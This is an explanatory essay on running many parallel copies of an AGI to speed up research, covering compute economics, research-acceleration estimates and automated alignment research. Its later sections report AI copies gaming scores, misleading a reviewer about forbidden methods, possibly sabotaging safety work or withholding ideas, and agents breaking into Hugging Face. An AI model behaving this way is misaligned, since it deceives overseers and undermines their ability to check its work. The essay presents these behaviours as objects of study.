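# Running many copies of an AGI in parallel to speed up research: the arguments for and against

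## One trained model, many running copies

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do. The leading AI companies want to build one and use it for research, starting with AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* observed in early 2026 that every frontier lab has AI systems that help build their own successors as a public milestone on its roadmap.

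A company that built an AGI capable of research could run as many copies of it as its computers could support, because the researcher would be software. Good researchers are scarce today. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest advances in AI (*When AI starts writing itself*, 2025). If an AGI were as good as the best of them, a company could put thousands or millions of copies on the same work.

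### Training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model. They feed it an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference the weights stay fixed, and the model takes input from a user or another program and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time.

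Training a model takes far more compute (computing power) than running one instance of it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, companies commonly train their best models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while a running instance needs only a few dozen. To start another instance, an engineer loads the same weights onto another few dozen chips, without repeating the training. By contrast, a medical school has to teach every surgeon from the beginning. Since one training run serves any number of instances, a company can justify spending far more on it than anyone could spend on educating one person.

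This gives an unusual return to anyone who acquires more chips, and Epoch AI sets out why in a small model. Write f(T, I) for the output of a system trained with compute T and run with compute I. The output might be lines of code of a certain quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

- Doubling I doubles the output, because twice as many copies produce twice as much.
- Developers can trade training against inference. If they cut training compute by a factor of x, they can get the same output by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c, so that f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c).

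Setting x equal to T in the second equation and applying the first assumption makes output proportional to I·T^c. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose c is exactly 1 and a company uses 10^26 operations for training and the same for inference. Doubling inference alone doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. Doubling training alone also doubles output, because the better model produces more per chip. Doubling both doubles total compute and quadruples output.

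Developers can trade compute between training and inference. They can use more compute to train a small model to imitate a large one, so that each copy takes less compute to run. Or they can use less compute for training, let the model attempt each problem many times, and keep the best attempt. But these trades usually work over only a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI expects them to stop working eventually.

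The more troublesome assumption is that twice as many copies produce twice as much. This is probably close to true for answering customers' questions, but it is much less obvious for research, where one result often has to wait for another. Epoch AI lists it among the unrealistic features of the model. Much of the dispute about running many AGIs is over how badly the assumption fails.

### What copies have in common

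A copy is one running instance of a trained model, with its own task and its own working memory. Writers on present-day systems usually call a copy an "agent" when it carries out long tasks with software tools. An organisation's fleet is all the copies it runs at the same time. A swarm is a group of copies that exchange messages and divide work among themselves. A fleet doesn't have to contain a swarm, since a million copies could serve a million customers without communicating with each other. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes millions of copies that can each act independently on unrelated tasks.

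Every copy has the same weights, and so the same skills, general knowledge and dispositions. If the model is good at algebra but careless about units, every copy is too. Even identical twins who had sat through the same lessons would be less alike. This uniformity is convenient when the model is reliable, but it also means that a fault in the model can appear in thousands of places at once, which engineers call a correlated failure.

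Copies do not share their context, which is the instructions, documents and intermediate results each one is working with. If one copy spends Monday tracking down a bug, the others cannot use what it found on Tuesday unless it has left a note where they can read it, or the developers have trained the weights further on its work and loaded the new weights everywhere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, points out that identical instances could even pool the raw adjustments that training makes to their weights. People have no way of doing anything similar.

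Genewein and colleagues also stress that an owner can duplicate a program's memory state as well as its code. A company could therefore let one copy spend a week learning a large codebase, save its state, and start fifty more copies from it. All fifty-one would have the week's experience and diverge from then on.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) works out the consequences of copying a different sort of software mind, the "em" or brain emulation, which reproduces the signals in one particular person's brain. The economics of copying ems is much the same as for trained models, though ems are not trained models themselves. Employers train one em and then copy it, so the training cost per worker falls towards zero. Most of the work in Hanson's imagined economy goes to copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. These copies cost a half or a third as much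 as longer-lived workers, but anything they might have learned from the job is wasted.

### More copies, faster copies, smarter copies

Someone who wants more thinking from AI can run more copies, run each copy faster, or build a better model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* from the same year. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this with the difference between humans and other animals. Giving a dog a thousand years, or using a thousand dogs, would still not produce a proof of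 a theorem.

A fleet of AGI copies is a step toward collective superintelligence, but it does not automatically qualify. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group. Corporations fall short of that, although they can do things no individual could, provided the job splits into many human-sized pieces that can be done in parallel. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem. They allow that such a system might be a collective of millions of instances.

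Running more copies and running each copy faster both take up the same hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em (an emulated human brain) is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a million times faster or slower than a person. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* says that doubling the speed doubles the computing needed but leaves the memory needed about the same. So the chips that run ten copies at human speed could, roughly, run one copy at ten times human speed. With today's kind of model, however, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects owners to lose some efficiency when they trade copies for speed, as he writes in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness.

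Suppose a laboratory can pay for 100 copy-days of work. It could run 100 copies for one day, or one copy for 100 days. If the job is to check 100 unrelated proofs, each a day's work, both arrangements get all the proofs checked. The only difference is that the 100 copies finish in a day, while the single copy takes more than three months.

Suppose the job is to tune an experiment through 100 day-long rounds, where the settings for each round depend on the result of the one before. A single copy working for 100 days reaches round 100 and can draw on the results of the previous 99. In one day, 100 copies can finish only round one. They can try 100 different settings in that round and keep the best, which may well make some later rounds unnecessary. But no copy can start round two until round one has produced a result, and even then each copy has seen only its own attempt, so somebody has to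 collect and compare 100 reports.

If one copy works 100 times faster than a person, it could do the thinking for either job in a day. It would finish the experiment in a day only if the experiment also ran 100 times faster. If each round needs a day of machine time, or a day for bacteria to grow, the copy would spend most of its time waiting. Amodei likewise notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the fast copies he describes.

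*Superintelligence 5* lists three disadvantages of using more minds rather than faster ones: the task has to be split into parallel parts, the parts have to communicate, and no single piece of work is finished as quickly. Someone who looks up a fact at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people looking at once find it only a bit sooner. The guide infers that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. It considers one exception, that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another. Copies of one model start with less of that variety, and their owner has to supply it through different instructions, materials or further training.

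Even so, the number of copies may be the easiest of the three to increase, since the owner already has the weights and needs only more chips. Adding copies may also lead to gains in the other two. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, and using the copies for AI research is the obvious way for that to happen, because they would look for methods that make the next copies faster or more capable.

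### Where the idea came from

The idea of machines designing better machines is older than the idea of running many copies of one. The mathematician I. J. Good was the first to describe machines improving on their own design. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger one. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he called the expected result an "intelligence explosion", the name still used today. Bostrom (2014) distinguished speed, number and quality, and listed easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds. Hanson (2016) described an economy based on copying, in which most wages go to the copies of about a thousand people. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that numbers alone could be dangerous, estimating that the compute used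 to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Aschenbrenner (2024) applied similar arithmetic to AI research and concluded that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *AI 2027* (2025) turned the idea into a dated scenario about a fictional company. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

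Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Aschenbrenner's essay opens with this passage but ends the quotation just before the condition.

Laboratories now run thousands of agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 in a single OpenAI test in July 2026, during which agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Whether such agents are AGI is disputed. Genewein and colleagues, who require only that an AGI match a median person on most cognitive tasks, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

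Supporters of running many AGI copies expect them to compress decades of research into years. Some opponents object that the copies might be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and that people could lose the ability to supervise or stop them. Others object that even perfectly obedient copies would give their owner too much power, in the form of a workforce that no rival or government could match. Sceptics doubt that extra copies would add much, since research also needs experiments, compute and time, which more thinking does not easily replace.

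## The case that many copies would compress decades of research into years

The argument for running many copies starts from the shortage of good researchers. A laboratory can buy another microscope within weeks, but another biologist takes some twenty-five years to grow up and train. Supporters expect copies to end that shortage. They also expect faster research to bring cures, cheap energy and wealth, so they think every year of delay does harm.

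Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects them to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. Besides analysing data, they would choose the experiments, tell technicians or robots how to run them, and invent new methods.

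Amodei expects so much because he thinks a few discoveries, made by a small number of people, drive most of the progress in biology. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but it took them about 25 years to turn it into a general way of editing genes. With more good people thinking about the problem, someone might have seen the possibility sooner.

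He also lists five things that would hold back even a country of geniuses:

- The outside world has its own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but they cannot choose between them without results from larger accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, however much computing they use.
- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical trials and a reluctance to change their habits.
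- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can break.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, the copies might develop laboratory methods for answering questions that now require live animals.

If a disease kills a million people a year and the copies would find a cure ten years before people could, starting them now would save ten million lives, and each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument against capping AI progress, which is that a cap would also delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that people could use a hundred times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts. All of these gains depend on how much the copies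 would speed up research.

### How three centuries could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a decade of AI research could produce more than 300 years of technological progress. They count the decade from the point when AI systems contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers do, and ask how much that contribution would grow over those ten years.

In their conservative scenario, power shortages prevent larger training runs, and using AI to improve AI does not lead to runaway improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the compute for running models doubles each year. The amount of research AI can do therefore grows fivefold each year, or about ten million times over ten years, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

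Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, partly because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times the effort in one year makes research only about thirty times faster. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase in effort. A ten-million-fold increase would produce a little over three centuries of progress in a decade.

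Tripling the progress takes about 17,000 times the effort, so the case for a fast decade is quite robust to mistakes about how quickly AI research effort would grow. If effort only doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, the decade would still contain about a century of progress.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that thinking can replace everything else research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by supposing that thinking makes up 70% of what goes into research, and physical work and equipment the other 30%. If the physical part does not grow at all, an immediate tenfold speed-up takes 3.7 times more thinking than it otherwise would. To be cautious, they raise the requirement by a factor of ten, to a 10,000-fold increase over the decade, and the estimated ten-million-fold increase is still far above that. But in their formula, enough thinking can make up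 for any shortage of equipment, which many sceptics deny.

A footnote to the paper gives a more pessimistic formula and credits the point to Phil Trammell. Copies would do the easily divided work first, so the remaining work would increasingly consist of experiments that have to run one after another, where extra researchers hardly help. In this version, every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still thirteen times today's rate, but the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once they include this, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

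They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They don't present this as a reason to hurry, because people would have to make decisions about the new technology without thinking any faster. They point out that if the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

### What software researchers could do that people cannot

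Many copies of an AGI would differ from a very large staff in some ways that counting research effort in human equivalents doesn't capture. Of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list, exact copying and pooled learning matter most for adding researchers. A new employee may need months to learn how a laboratory works and which approaches have failed there, while a duplicate of an experienced copy would already know.

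Each copy would also have advantages over a human researcher. Current models can read several books in seconds, and future ones could hold far more in working memory than a person can. A copy could read every paper on a chemical compound before proposing an experiment with it. Its owner could move it to a better computer, or pause it for a month while a culture grows and then resume it without any loss of memory.

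MacAskill and Moorhouse add that developers could train AI researchers in ways that no human lifetime allows. A model might spend the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that people discovered five years earlier. It could also be expert in many fields at once. Every copy of a broadly trained model would know both tropical medicine and polymer chemistry, for example, so work on a problem that needs both wouldn't have to wait for two specialists to meet, as it usually does now.

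The computer chip industry illustrates the difference in hiring speed. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people is expensive and takes years. A company could increase its number of artificial researchers twentyfold within hours by reassigning chips from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

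The copies would also become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues think the compute cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Genewein and colleagues apply this argument only to the thinking part of research. A staff twenty times as large would still have to run experiments and collect data, and extra compute helps with that more in some fields than in others. But they consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

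### What AI systems have produced so far

In 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 workflows. If one programmer translated 500 lines each working day, the same job would take more than four years.

Translating a program suits many parallel copies unusually well. Different copies can work on different files, and the old program already specifies what each part of the new one should do, a guide that research seldom has.

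The mathematics that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 is much closer to research. On 6 October OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), released 722 manuscripts from one unreleased model, which had also produced its claimed Navier–Stokes solution the month before. Many of them came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of established theorems may be lower than 722.

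Other claims from 2026 vary in how well established they are. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers.

The most thoroughly checked major result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with an internal version of the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean language and its main mathematics library, certified it the next day.

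A computer check could mislead people if the checking program had a bug, or if the theorem in the code were not the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community ran several independent checkers to guard against bugs. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

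The proof is therefore very probably correct. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised version that Alpöge says he has also proved. In early December no journal had published a human-readable account, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem, had not decided whether to award the prize.

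It is hard to say how much time AI saved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. By that forecast, the proof came about nine years early. But Alessandro Maria Masullo was already working on a different proof without AI. His manuscript was 940 pages long, though he said it was far from ready.

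Within days, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study. Anthropic also announced a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. That proof should be treated as the company's claim until outsiders have checked it as thoroughly as the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that an AI system can contribute to research at the highest level, but weaker evidence that large fleets of copies would speed research up. Alpöge says he steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. We can't infer from this whether a thousand copies would have achieved much more than ten.

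Mathematics was also a likely place for early success. MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected the largest speed-ups in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

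### Whether the physical world sets the pace

Suppose a fleet of AGI copies designs a thousand promising drugs for Alzheimer's disease in an afternoon. Further thinking may improve the list, but somebody still has to give the drugs to patients and wait to find out which ones work.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects more generally that AI systems need contact with the world to improve. A system gets good at what it can practise, and practice requires a sign of success or failure. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of code. For most other work, it has descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the job step by step. Reed suggests that training a model on such material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

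He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because copies could not tell whether they were improving at a task they did not yet understand. Even in programming, automatic graders are imperfect: on one well-known test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the graders accept. Copies confined to a data centre might therefore improve at their tests without improving at the work.

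Reed admits that some of this is guesswork. The Riemann proof does not refute him, since a copy can use Lean to check a proof without any contact with the outside world, and few sciences have a comparable check. His objection is weaker against copies that work outside the data centre. If ten thousand laboratories each used a copy, and the owner trained the model on what all of them learned, the model would soon have more laboratory experience than any person could acquire. Reed agrees that AI systems could learn from wide use, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

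Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the vaccine's emergency use almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice.

People then have to adopt what researchers discover. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sets out a framework he developed with Sayash Kapoor. Developers turn a new capability into products, early users try them out, and eventually organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, and it did not work. They took 40 years to learn to carry power to where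 it was needed and to rearrange the entire factory accordingly.

Laboratories might have to go through something similar. A building laid out for twenty scientists who run a few careful experiments a month would gain little from a million copies that could plan thousands. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between AI research and technological progress. If the lag is closer to Narayanan's decades, many of the people in the argument about delay would die before the cures reached them. Narayanan makes an exception for some future break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

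MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress depends on the average across all fields. A decade could contain a century of progress even if medicine made none, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced fast enough. This supports their estimate but does little for the argument about delay, which relies heavily on medicine. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted.

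Proponents reply more convincingly that thinking can replace some experiments in the laboratory sciences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to match one year of AlphaFold's output. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and researchers have no comparable record of how the whole human body responds to new drugs.

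Where experiments remain necessary, copies could choose them better. Suppose finding a cure would normally take ten two-year trials, run one after another because each depends on what researchers learned from the last failure. If the copies chose well enough to need only three, the work would take six years instead of twenty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on planning the most useful experiments. The number of trials saved would depend on how well the copies could predict failures, and Reed's objection applies here too.

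Amodei argues that clinical trials could become shorter. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients and time to detect any benefit. They could detect a large effect sooner, and regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in under a year. A large effect would shorten trials less for a drug that people take at fifty to prevent dementia at eighty.

Robots could increase the number of experiments that run at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse say today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", so they expect AI systems to begin by directing human workers. But the incentive to build better robots would be strong. They calculate that a $100,000 robot able to replace a worker on $50,000 a year could do $250,000 worth of work annually, because it would run almost continuously, and would pay for itself in less than six months.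 Such robots would ease a shortage of laboratory workers, but they would not speed up biological processes such as the growth of a tumour in a mouse.

Competition might make institutions move faster as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country waived its permit rules and let automated factories spread as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other governments would then be under pressure to do the same. New technology would reach people sooner, but partly because governments had removed checks meant to protect the public.

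## The case that safety research needs many copies too

A company that can use many copies of an AGI for medicine or mathematics can also use them for research on making AI safe. Some safety researchers think companies will have to do this. If copies take over capability research, which makes AI systems better at their tasks, while only people do safety research, powerful new models may arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

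*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help people build more capable AI systems. In the other, people get help handling more capable AI systems from ones they can already use safely. Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios in which the first loop speeds up enormously while safety still depends on people, who are few and work slowly.

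His main concern is alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Current methods do not do this reliably. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in lectures that 80,000 Hours published in November 2026 that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores in training, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

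Carlsmith wants developers to aim for an AI system that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, though he does not expect the first copies to solve the whole problem. Building such a system should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do that research too. So if people could make superintelligence safe without help, they could also build the research system along the way, and it would do the remaining work much faster. If they could not make superintelligence safe alone, they might still do it with the system's help.

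Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its copies become good enough to do research. It could use all the copies to extend its lead, while understanding its models less and less. Or it could assign most of the copies to safety research for several months without falling behind, provided it has judged its lead correctly.

### OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher

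OpenAI adopted a version of this strategy before any AI system could carry it out. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to expand that researcher's work. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate work that was too difficult for them to judge alone. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI set a four-year goal and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

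OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, the team never received anything close to that share. Executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It also covered only the compute secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more chips. If the company's compute grew tenfold, the full amount promised would be 2% of the total.

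Before the team closed, it published experiments in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May. Two years later, he and other researchers gave the same supervision problem to copies of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted to automate alignment research because they had more promising directions than people to pursue them (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026). They chose a problem in which a strong model learns from examples supplied by a much weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

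Each training method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% closes 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies shared their findings on a forum, and each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a run without those suggestions, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

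The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the copies had worked on. But it made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic points out that this test covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method. The company also found that the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, which would make their methods less useful with other models and data.

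In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as imitating a stronger model. The copy then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. All five copies could read the result before trying again. A method scored above zero only if it improved the model's results on all of the three to five tests, and the researchers rejected any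 method that damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the copies had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the copies took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

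Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the copies could revise theirs repeatedly. The copies' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its advantage is luck. The researchers see it as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, copies searching for promising methods, and people refining what the copies find. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

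In a fairer comparison from the same study, the team started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the copies choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the copies may not need people to suggest where to begin on problems with a clear score. Working together may also help the copies. When five copies could no longer read one another's results, they closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%, though the researchers ran each arrangement only once.

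The study also included a test closer to what a company would do with a new model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. These scores cover only the ten faults, and Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

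### Work that nobody can score

Both experiments gave the copies a score to improve, but much alignment research has no such score. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, because experiments usually expose mistakes sooner or later. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out whether a safety plan covers every way a future model could go wrong. People can only think and argue about such questions, as philosophers do, and they often still disagree.

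Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating safety research could produce false confidence even if no copy tries to deceive anyone. Developers cannot release a powerful model just to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence. Copies that learn from reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss. Some of these will be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model taking it.

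Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things. Suppose five reviewers each fail to notice a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If they share a blind spot that causes the failures, all five will miss it one time in ten, and adding more copies will not help. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment could go badly wrong in this way even when each piece of evidence is sound.

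Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that AI may speed up programming and capability research more than it speeds up alignment research or governance. People would then be less prepared for each level of capability than if AI had not accelerated research. If capability research went ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, a model that was ten years away would arrive in one year, and safety researchers would by then have done five years' worth of work instead of ten.

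The August experiment gives some support to Ord's argument. Its copies could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only after a model has worked for days, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Carlsmith replies that capability research has this problem too. A company planning its next model has to make judgements that no benchmark can settle, and it has strong commercial reasons to find better ways of checking AI work. But he admits that if a mistake in capability research ruins a training run, the company can try again, whereas a mistake in a safety assessment might lead it to release a dangerous model.

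His better reply is to start with work that people can check and use it to improve the checking. For instance, copies could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find the errors they had missed. A fleet could run many such experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also think better methods of supervision are needed, but they say existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that may share the same flaws. So far, the case for automated safety research is much stronger for correcting known faults than for deciding whether a model is safe overall.

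### If the researchers are misaligned

Misaligned copies might do safety research badly on purpose. Carlsmith compares checking their research to reviewing the work of an employee who wants the company to fail. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. Ord adds that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could build them into the successor it helped design, so one misaligned model could corrupt every later generation.

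In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, a copy resubmitted the same method for a luckier score, but in eight, a copy misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. This is only mildly reassuring, since the researchers say their copies were not trying hard to avoid detection.

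Carlsmith suggested in 2025 that the first AI systems able to do this research may not be scheming against their developers, because they may resemble the models of that time, which he thought were probably not scheming. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so his suggestion deserves less weight now. If the copies were scheming, developers might detect it, or they might give the copies only work that people could check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds relying on such checks frightening and would look for another plan first. Even if the checks were perfect, a copy could withhold its best ideas.

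### How much of the fleet safety would need

Suppose a company employs 400 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and its next model requires 84,000 researcher-weeks of capability work. The model will take 210 weeks, during which the safety researchers will do 21,000 researcher-weeks of work. The company then acquires 10,000 copies. Assume that each does as much capability research as one person, and that the amount of work done is proportional to the number of researchers.

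| Copies on safety | Weeks until the next model | Researcher-weeks of safety work, if a copy equals a person | Researcher-weeks of safety work, if a copy equals a quarter of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 10 | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 16 | 79,000 | 21,000 |

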